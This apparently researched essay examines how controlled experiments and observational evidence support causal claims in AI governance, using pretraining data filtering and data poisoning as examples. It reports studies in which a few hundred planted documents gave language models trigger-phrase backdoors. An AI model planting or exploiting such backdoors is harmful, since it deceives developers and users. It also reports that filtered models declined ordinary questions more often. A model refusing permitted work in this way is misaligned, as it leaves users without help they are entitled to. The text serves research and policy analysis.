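# Controlled Experiments and Observational Evidence in AI Governance: What Each Can Establish About Causes

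## What is a causal claim about an AI system?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company commitments that regulate how developers build, test and release artificial intelligence. Much of it rests on claims about cause and effect, such as that a training choice makes a model dangerous, that a model helps people do harm, or that a safeguard works. There are two broad kinds of evidence for these claims. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide which cases receive a change and then compare them with cases that don't. In an observational study, researchers use cases that nobody assigned, such as models that companies have already released, logs of customer use, or accident reports. How far to trust a claim depends a good deal on which kind of evidence supports it.

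A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict text from hundreds of millions of documents. Some of those documents cover hazardous subjects, such as how to engineer viruses, and a developer can remove them before training begins. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments attached to the AI Act, commits developers who sign it to reduce a model's risks if they judge them unacceptable. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists filtering and cleaning the training data as one suitable way to do this. If a legislature made filtering compulsory, would models become less dangerous?

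### Two worlds, one of them unobserved

Answering this requires comparing a world in which the legislature passes the rule with a world, identical until that day, in which it does not. Only one of these will happen, and the central difficulty of all causal research is that we cannot observe the other, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, a difficulty that Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In his example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year in a new arithmetic programme. The school has her test score at the end of that year, but no further data about her will reveal the score she would have earned in the standard programme.

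The same gap exists for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Other researchers later trained the model further on the missing genomes and improved some of its capabilities that could be misused. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had filtered nothing. The effect of the filter is therefore unknown too.

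Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a unit stays the same over time, or that two units are alike. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the lamp has been flickering. The second way is to expose some units to the treatment and others to a control condition, then estimate the average difference over a population rather than the effect on any one unit. Both depend on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test with the data.

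### The causal effect defined

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carry this reasoning over to AI models. They start from a training recipe, written ψ, which covers everything a developer controls in making a model: the architecture, the data, the settings of the training process. A treatment *a* is a change to the recipe. The outcome *y* is whatever property the researchers care about, so that *y*(*a*) is the outcome with the change and *y*(∅) the outcome of the unmodified recipe. The causal effect is then

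τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

or, in words, the expected outcome with the treatment minus the expected outcome without it, for a given recipe. The E, for expected value, is there because training involves chance and two runs of one recipe can come out differently. To take invented figures: if models from a company's present recipe average 50 percent on a test of hazardous biology, and would average 35 percent after filtering, the effect of filtering on that score is −15 percentage points.

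The notation is useful mainly because it shows what the phrase "filter the training data" leaves open, including what the treatment is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on unfiltered text and on text passed through one of two filters. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in pretraining and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. The milder filter worked the same way in pretraining, but in the final phase a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless, so only about 5 percent were removed. These are two treatments that may have different effects, so a statute that merely requires filtering does not define a single effect to estimate.

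The control condition needs the same care. Some leading developers have said publicly that they already filter their pretraining data. They would presumably continue without the rule, so the rule would change little for them even if filtering works well. The rule's effect also depends on compliance. Medical researchers face this problem when patients do not take the pills a trial assigns to them. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, explain that the usual remedy is to compare the groups as originally assigned, whatever the patients did afterwards. That comparison gives the effect of offering a treatment, which can differ from the effect of taking it. Similarly, a legislature can require filtering, but some companies will do it badly, so the effect of the requirement can differ from the effect of filtering done well.

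### Comparing like with like

To estimate a treatment's average effect over a population, researchers need two groups that differ in the treatment and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, use depression as an example. About a third of untreated cases remit within six months, so a patient's recovery after a new therapy is weak evidence that the therapy worked. Comparing patients who chose the therapy with patients who declined it is hardly better, because the more severely ill, or the more hopeful, may be more likely to choose it. Random assignment prevents severity, hope and any unmeasured trait from influencing which group a patient joins. Each group's outcomes then indicate what would have happened to the other group under the opposite condition.

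This holds on average but can fail badly in a particular trial. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* recounts the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's example of the smallest possible controlled trial, in which a coin toss decides which of two patients gets the drug. If the treated patient does better, the drug may have worked, or she may have been healthier to begin with. With hundreds of patients, such chance differences become less likely and matter less. Researchers who train models have a further advantage because they can start two runs from the same recipe and change only the data.

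Confounding is one of two common errors in studies where nobody assigns the treatment. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, year after year, in large and representative samples. The bookshelves don't protect anyone's gums. Income and education affect both how many books people own and how well they look after their teeth, and a bigger sample would only measure the same misleading pattern more precisely. With data filtering, the obvious confounder is the developer's general caution. A developer careful enough to filter its data may also train its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor its users. If few incidents involve its models, those other precautions may be the entire reason.

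Selection bias is error that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from those left out. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* illustrates it with film stars. If talent and good looks are unrelated in the general population, but an actor needs enough of one or the other to become famous, then the plainer famous actors will tend to be more talented, because plain actors without talent never became famous. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the term traditionally referred to any unrepresentative sample, while in causal research it means that presence in the sample depends on both the exposure and the outcome, as fame depends on both talent and looks. AI incident reports can have both problems. They cover only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and if developers that filter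 their data also report accidents more diligently, filtering could appear to cause accidents.

### Capability, tendency and harm

So far the outcome *y* has been a test score, but the legislature asked about danger. "Less dangerous" can refer to what a model can do, what it tends to do, or the harm that follows. European rules already separate some of these meanings. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Propensities include a tendency to make things up, and affordances are features of a model's set-up and access that also affect risk. The law firm BCLP gives offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of capabilities, and misalignment with human intent and unreliable performance as examples of propensities.

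A model's capabilities can differ from its propensities. A model may be able to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure but nearly always decline, or it may comply at once and get the procedure wrong. The same treatment may also affect capabilities and propensities differently. To reconcile their findings with those of other groups, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data can suppress precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but does much less against propensities such as toxicity, which require no particular knowledge.

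A filter's effect on harm is even less direct, because someone must also want to cause harm, find the materials, have the skill and escape detection. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, depends in part on the resources and goals of outsiders whom the developer does not control. A filter could therefore lower a model's capability without reducing harm, for instance if the people who intend harm already have the same information from elsewhere.

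### Why nobody can run the ideal experiment

Bashir and colleagues recommend that researchers begin any causal question by imagining the trial that would settle it, including its population, intervention, comparison, outcome and follow-up period, even if nobody could carry it out. For the filtering rule, the population would be frontier models, the most capable of their day. Researchers would run each training recipe many times and randomly choose which runs used filtered data. They would then release the models into matched societies, half with the rule and half without it, and count the injuries over several years.

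The training half of this is too expensive. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and König and colleagues observe that developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. Even a single pair of runs would exceed most budgets, and it would give a poor estimate of the two averages in the definition.

Money would not buy the other half of the comparison when the outcome is harm to society, because the unit is then a whole society and there is no second copy of it. Countries are a weak substitute because they differ in many ways and software crosses borders. People in a country without the rule will use models from a country with it, and vice versa. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Such an experiment could also be unethical. Bashir and colleagues note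 that it would be wrong to assign people at random to smoke, and the same objection applies to releasing a model that one believes to be hazardous in order to count the consequences. If the model's weights were public, nobody could recall the copies afterwards.

### Four kinds of validity

Every real study replaces some part of that experiment with something feasible. König and colleagues group the resulting risks under four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. Let β̂ be the number a study reports, β the value it would approach with unlimited data, and τ the causal effect.

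Statistical validity is whether an estimate is likely to be close to the true value, given the number and noisiness of the observations. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with the filter and one without, and the filtered model scores two points lower. Another pair of runs might reverse the order, in which case a legislature that acted on the first pair would have responded to random variation between runs.

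Something other than the intervention may cause even a stable difference. Internal validity is whether the intervention produced the measured difference in the cases studied, or β = τ. Filtering shrinks the data, so a filtered model might do worse on a biology test only because it trained on less text. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this by repeating a little of the filtered models' data, so that every model processed the same 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

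External validity is whether an effect found in the cases studied also holds for the target system, which is the model and real setting the policy covers. In the notation, this requires the effects to be equal, τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ), where ψ′ is the recipe studied and ψ is the recipe of interest. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and were not trained to follow instructions. They are not competitive even with other open models of their size. A much more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed, and a rule based on the small models would then protect less than expected.

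The remaining issue is construct validity, which is whether what the researchers manipulated and measured is what the question is about. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless biological knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can fail such a test and still help an attacker who pastes the missing documents into the conversation. König and colleagues apply the term only to cheap substitutes for an original treatment or measure, and set aside whether the original measure was any good. The broader usage is more helpful for policy. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* when they ask how well a study's interventions, measures, settings and participants match the ideas they are meant to represent.

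The available sources of evidence have different weaknesses. Small-model experiments, in which researchers train small models with and without one change, have strong internal validity, but their results may not carry over to large models. Comparisons of released models involve systems closer to the size that matters, but developers chose each recipe for their own reasons, so confounding is always a concern. Randomized trials with people, which Paskov and colleagues call human uplift studies, measure how access to an AI system changes performance on a task relative to a control group, but the task may not closely resemble the real activity. Records of use and harm include usage logs, employment data and incident reports. For example, according to BCLP, developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These records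 are the most direct evidence of harm, but they usually lack a control group.

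## What can a controlled experiment on small models establish?

Developers cannot afford to train a frontier model twice just to compare the results, but small models are much cheaper. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 521 million parameters on two specialised processors, and their largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight. Researchers can afford to train dozens of models this small, which makes the training half of the ideal experiment feasible.

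### How a training experiment works

Researchers start with a training recipe, the control version, and change one item in it to make a treated version. They train each version several times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the software's random choices, chiefly the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the training data. They then give every trained model the same test and subtract the control models' average score from the treated models' average.

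It can be hard to change only one thing. A filter that removes hazardous virology also removes some ordinary scientific prose, so a model might do worse on biology questions because it was trained on less scientific text overall. With their milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues kept the share of scientific text roughly constant in the last phase of training by replacing the removed documents with ones that had been flagged but had passed the second check.

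The researchers decide which runs get the filter, so a developer's general caution cannot confound the comparison. If the two sets of runs are otherwise trained the same way, any difference in their scores must come from the filter or from chance, and adding runs reduces the effect of chance. König and colleagues therefore regard controlled experiments on small models as strong on internal validity, and on statistical validity if researchers train enough models.

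Researchers can also assign causes that are rare or hidden in the outside world, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. Some poisoned models have a backdoor, meaning they misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, and a developer's usual tests can miss this. Nobody could compile a reliable list of poisoned and unpoisoned commercial models to compare, but researchers can make the comparison by poisoning some of their own models and leaving others unpoisoned.

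Another advantage is that researchers can restart training from any saved copy of a model and change the conditions, whereas an economist cannot rerun the second half of a recession with a different interest rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point with different mixtures of data. They could do this because the developers of this open model had published copies saved during training.

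Researchers can also vary the strength of an intervention. Rathi and Radford removed between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens from the training data of their 521-million-parameter models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. This let them measure how much ordinary biology a model loses as the filter removes more text.

### Telling an effect from noise

Runs of the same training recipe vary with the random seed, and that variation can be measured. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model five times with new starting values, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the model's prediction error was 0.0076 with new starting values, 0.0072 with a new data order, and 0.0082 with both, so changing either one alone produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

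An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a laboratory trains three models with a filter and three without, and the filtered models average 1.5 points lower on a test of hazardous biology. Suppose also that scores from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to shift it, is

SE = √(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

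The measured difference is smaller than its own standard error. Even if the filter did nothing, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in more than a third of such experiments. With 20 seeds in each group, the standard error would fall to √(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.6 points, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance in only about one experiment in fifty. The laboratory would have to train 40 models instead of six, because halving the standard error requires four times as many runs.

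*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without a preliminary phase on artificial data, using three random seeds for each version. With the extra phase, the average score over a range of tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three same-seed comparisons, so that gain is probably real. On a test of grammar, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A team that had trained only one pair of models could have concluded that the extra phase harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

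Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. A test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points because a different 1,000 questions would have given a different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was about twice that large. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting "differences finer than our ruler could resolve". The test itself may add noise too, since many models choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that a single model's scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth about 3 points.

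Training is often more stable than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) used ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found largely consistent results, with some exceptions. Because of those exceptions, a single run may be unrepresentative. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends checking that a gain exceeds the variation between seeds before concluding that one dataset is better than another.

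Many teams cannot afford to repeat every training run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran each experiment once because of the cost. As a partial check, it repeated the last tenth of one training run three times with different data. The average score barely moved, though some individual tests shifted by more than a point. This probably understates the noise, because the three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes another inexpensive substitute for large models, which is to measure how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved copies from a single run.

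### Poisoned data: a share or a number?

Developers train larger models on more text. The extra text makes these models harder to poison if an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, but not if a certain number of documents is enough. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

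Earlier experiments could not distinguish these possibilities well because researchers had trained models of every size on the same amount of data. Souly and colleagues instead trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Because larger models were trained on more clean data, the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. For instance, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

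Model size and the amount of training data had increased together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the effect of dilution. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Datasets then ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and there were 24 combinations. The team trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

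The team saw no successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. They measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 corresponds to visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 at all four sizes. Researchers can distinguish an effect this large from noise with fewer than 20 seeds.

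If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter model. The experiment rules that out for this attack. It doesn't show that the required number is exactly constant, because the team tested only three quantities of poisoned documents. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so the thresholds for two sizes could differ by a factor of up to 2.5.

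Later experiments show that the number of poisoned examples does not always determine the outcome. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a model that has already completed pretraining. In one experiment, the researchers tried to plant a harmless behaviour, answering in German when a prompt contained a certain name. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never did so. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of a particular kind, it answered in German 72 percent of the time. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect was greatest when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

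The answer also depends on which outcome the researchers measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted data with matching clean models, and looked at general quality instead of a hidden trigger. The proportional increase in perplexity on ordinary text, Δ, roughly followed the corrupted share of the data, ε, according to a power law:

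Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^*a*

Here C and *a* are fitted to the results, and doubling the corrupted share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. Both changed with model size and training length. The corrupted share is therefore a useful measure of dose for general quality, although the number of documents was the better measure for the gibberish backdoor.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the additional training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, though they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence on survival. In that study, researchers planted text that favoured one of two entities. In a model of 65 million parameters, the preference for that entity rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the poisoned share was 0.001, 0.01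 and 0.1 percent. About 40 percent of the effect survived training to follow instructions, compared with less than 15 percent in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A study of the smallest model alone would therefore have overstated the danger.

### What filtering changed and what it did not

O'Brien and colleagues asked instead what happens when developers take harmful material out. The scores below are percentages for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Guessing would yield about 25 percent on either biology test.

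| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Stricter filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The two biology tests differ in how much a model can gain by guessing. On the original multiple-choice test, a model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. For the second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. On that test, filtering the training data lowered scores to chance.

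Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in scores. The team also trained models with two other combinations of filters, and all four filtered models scored 6 to 9 points below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test and 10 to 12 points below it on the other. However, the team released one model for each version of the data, and their error bars show variation across repeated attacks on the same model, not across training runs. All four comparisons also depend on the same unfiltered model, and some of the filtered models probably shared a pretraining phase.

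The evidence that the milder filter improved general ability is much weaker. Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from one test, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage and its score rose from 47 to 54 percent. Without further runs, nobody can tell whether the change in data or the random seed caused the gain.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. A second experiment compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered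 models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. This suggests that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the model, and that the filtered models had never acquired it.

Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

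Rathi and Radford extended this work to models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their preferred method removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. Their largest model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though only a test on much larger models could confirm that this continues. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse on biology if individual words and phrases had been removed, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

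This agreement across a different topic, dataset and filter makes it more credible that filtering reduces knowledge. The side effects were less consistent. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, with three seeds for each version, the models whose training data had individual words removed declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Those whose data had whole documents removed also declined many ordinary questions. A rule that required filtering without specifying how could therefore make a model easier or harder to control.

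Policymakers already use such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as an effective mitigation against some unwanted capabilities, but warns about its cost and about errors in classifying documents. It also notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

### From an effect to its frequency

A controlled experiment can most easily show that an effect can occur. For example, Souly and colleagues poisoned 13-billion-parameter models with a few hundred bad documents, which counts against the claim that a large volume of clean data always protects a model from so few. Claims about the direction of an effect, or how it varies with dose, require more runs at several levels of the treatment.

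Claims about mechanism usually require additional control groups. For example, when Clarke and colleagues added clean examples to a poisoned dataset, their models began to answer in German. The added examples also made training longer, which might have been the real cause. The team therefore trained a model on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps. It still never answered in German, so longer training was not the explanation.

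These experiments do not show how often poisoning happens, because the researchers chose how many models to poison and how heavily. The expected harm from poisoning depends on how many attackers try, how often they get enough documents past a developer's checks, how often the backdoor survives the rest of training, and how much damage it does when someone triggers it. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents in the training data it takes to create a backdoor, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also planted every backdoor deliberately, and a fault that arises by itself may behave differently.

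Evidence about the other quantities has to come from outside these experiments. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. That figure concerns how easily outsiders can alter public sources of training data, and training more models could not have produced it.

The same applies to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to restore the missing knowledge might struggle to find suitable text. The biology test, its accompanying documents and similar sets for other subjects together cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to their developers, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They did not study whether such a cost would deter anyone, and further training runs would not show this.

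## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Rules on poisoning or filtering would mainly concern models trained with far more computing power than those Souly and colleagues or O'Brien and colleagues studied. Whether the results carry over is a question of external validity, and experiments on small models can't settle it alone, however many random seeds the researchers use.

### The extrapolator's circle

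Toxicologists face the same problem when they feed a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. The rats are a useful guide only if they respond as people would. To check this, toxicologists would apparently need to know how people respond, and then they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), his book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Similarly, a laboratory that studies data filtering trains small models with and without the filter because it cannot afford to train large ones both ways, but those are the runs that would show whether the small models are a reliable guide.

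One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, points out that ignorance would, oddly, make extrapolating easier to justify, because the less researchers know about the two systems, the fewer differences they can name.

The differences that matter can also be hard to correct for. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses the example of smaller school classes, which may help pupils more when their teachers are good. If a new district has worse teachers, economists can reweight the results of a trial to match them. This works only if good teaching makes as much difference in the new district as it did in the trial, and if smaller classes affect learning there through the same mechanism. Similarly, if large models can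 infer facts that a filter removed and small models cannot, no adjustment to the small models' results would reveal that ability.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the stand-in. They then compare the stand-in with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ, preferably at a late step through which any effect must pass. If that step looks the same in both, earlier differences evidently don't matter much, and researchers don't need to know every step in the target.

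His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Mice, rats and people begin to break the poisons down in a similar way, but only mice then detoxify the product very effectively. In rats the product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without giving the poisons to anyone, that rats were a better guide than mice to their effects on people.

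Khosrowi doubts that this will help with most policy questions, because a policymaker usually wants to know about an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target. One example is a plan to give out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in a region has ever received a net, data from that region cannot show what people there would do with one. In the aflatoxin case, by contrast, people had already eaten contaminated food, and many of them had developed liver cancer. The question was whether the cancer was caused by aflatoxins or by hepatitis B, which was also common among them.

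He does suggest testing parts of the chain separately, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Language models are well suited to this, since researchers with access to a finished model can test it as often as they like. For filtering, they could ask existing frontier models about discoveries published after their training data was collected. The answers would indicate how well a large model can infer facts it has never read, which is probably the step where it differs most from a small one. But this would test only one step, and for many unwanted behaviours researchers do not yet know the chain of causes even in small models.

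### How often small models have been right

Another approach is to check how often results from small models have predicted results from larger ones. If they usually have, that is some reason to trust small models again. This check requires training the larger models too, so even the larger models in these studies are still fairly small.

For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Training took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. Some datasets came from different sources, and others were versions of the same source with different filters. For every pair of datasets, the team checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better models at 1 billion parameters. "Better" meant a higher average score on ten multiple-choice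 tests.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The small models used roughly 2 percent of the computing power needed for the larger ones. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of these were probably close calls. Scores at 1 billion parameters varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the team averaged three runs to decide which dataset was better.

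The success rate also depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models ranked the datasets reliably with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how much a test's scores vary between seeds and how far apart it places the datasets. Small models can rank two datasets only if the gap between their scores is larger than the variation between seeds.

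Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked at a different outcome. They trained models on ten datasets, measured how well each model predicted six other collections of text, and checked whether the datasets that gave small models low error also did so for models with 760 million parameters. Agreement was generally strong for models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computing power to train. For models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less, agreement stayed strong on four of the six collections but weakened on the other two, both sets of questions and answers. The 40-million-parameter models were only 19 times smaller than the largest, but the difference in computing power was greater because larger models also train on more text.

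Six of the ten datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and so differed greatly. Results from a small model could correlate highly with those from a large one across such different datasets, even if the small model couldn't be used to rank two versions of the same dataset. Experiments on filtering usually have to rank versions of the same dataset.

Both studies also used models far smaller than those that most concern regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰, roughly 14,000 times fewer than that threshold. The 80 percent success rate applies to a much smaller increase in size, from 150 million parameters to 1 billion, and may not hold over a larger one.

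### When the ranking depends on the settings

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that changing only the training data and holding everything else constant, the usual advice for a controlled experiment, can give misleading results. One setting that researchers normally hold constant is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of training adjusts the model's parameters. The team trained 125-million-parameter models on a popular dataset and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. They used two similar, typical learning rates, with three seeds for each. The original dataset gave better results than the modified version at the lower rate, both in predicting text and on a set of five tests, but worse results at the slightly higher rate.

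They explain this by considering a single step of training. Let η be the learning rate and let *g* be the gradient on the training data, meaning the direction in which a change to the parameters would increase the model's error there fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let *g*ᵥ be the same kind of gradient for the text used to test the model, and let *H* describe how sharply the error on that text curves. The change in test error is then approximately

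Δℓ ≈ −η (*g*ᵥ · *g*) + (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

The first term is large when training on the dataset moves the model in a direction that also improves it on the test text. The second term measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so a dataset that is better on the first term can perform worse than another when the learning rate is high enough.

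Developers normally adjust the learning rate to suit their data, so in practice they would change the dataset and the training settings together. A small experiment with fixed settings instead measures the effect of a new dataset under settings that may happen to suit the old one. Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings for every dataset at a given model size.

Their remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term has little effect. They tested it by ranking 23 datasets with 125-million-parameter models and comparing the results with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose above 0.95. In a related comparison with a different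 target model, the correlation stayed below 0.75 for all three types of small model trained at ordinary rates.

A mathematical proof supports the method only for a much simpler class of models. The correlation of 0.95 is also only for general error in predicting text. A model trained so slowly is presumably much weaker than it could be, so the method seems better suited to ranking datasets than to studying dangerous abilities.

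Large effects are probably less vulnerable to this problem. The two datasets whose order reversed were versions of the same collection and had similar results. The filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested, however, lowered scores on the stricter biology test to about the level of guessing. A small change in the learning rate seems unlikely to reverse a difference that large in the same models, though the difference could be smaller or larger in models of another size.

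### Scaling laws as predictions

A ranking tells a regulator which of two treatments works better, but not how large the difference would be in a frontier model. Researchers often estimate such quantities with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to models of several sizes and then extend to larger ones. The version in *DataDecide* is

*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*

where *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, and *C* is the computing power spent on training. The researchers estimate *A*, α and *E* from the small models. *E* is the error that would remain however much computing power they used. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times more computing power would leave about 79 percent of the removable error.

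König and colleagues note that a claim that a scaling law exists is usually a claim about external validity. Results from small models show that a curve fits the sizes tested, but predictions for larger models depend on the curve continuing beyond those sizes. Sometimes it does, and König and colleagues cite the example of Bi and colleagues (2024), who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousand times less computing power.

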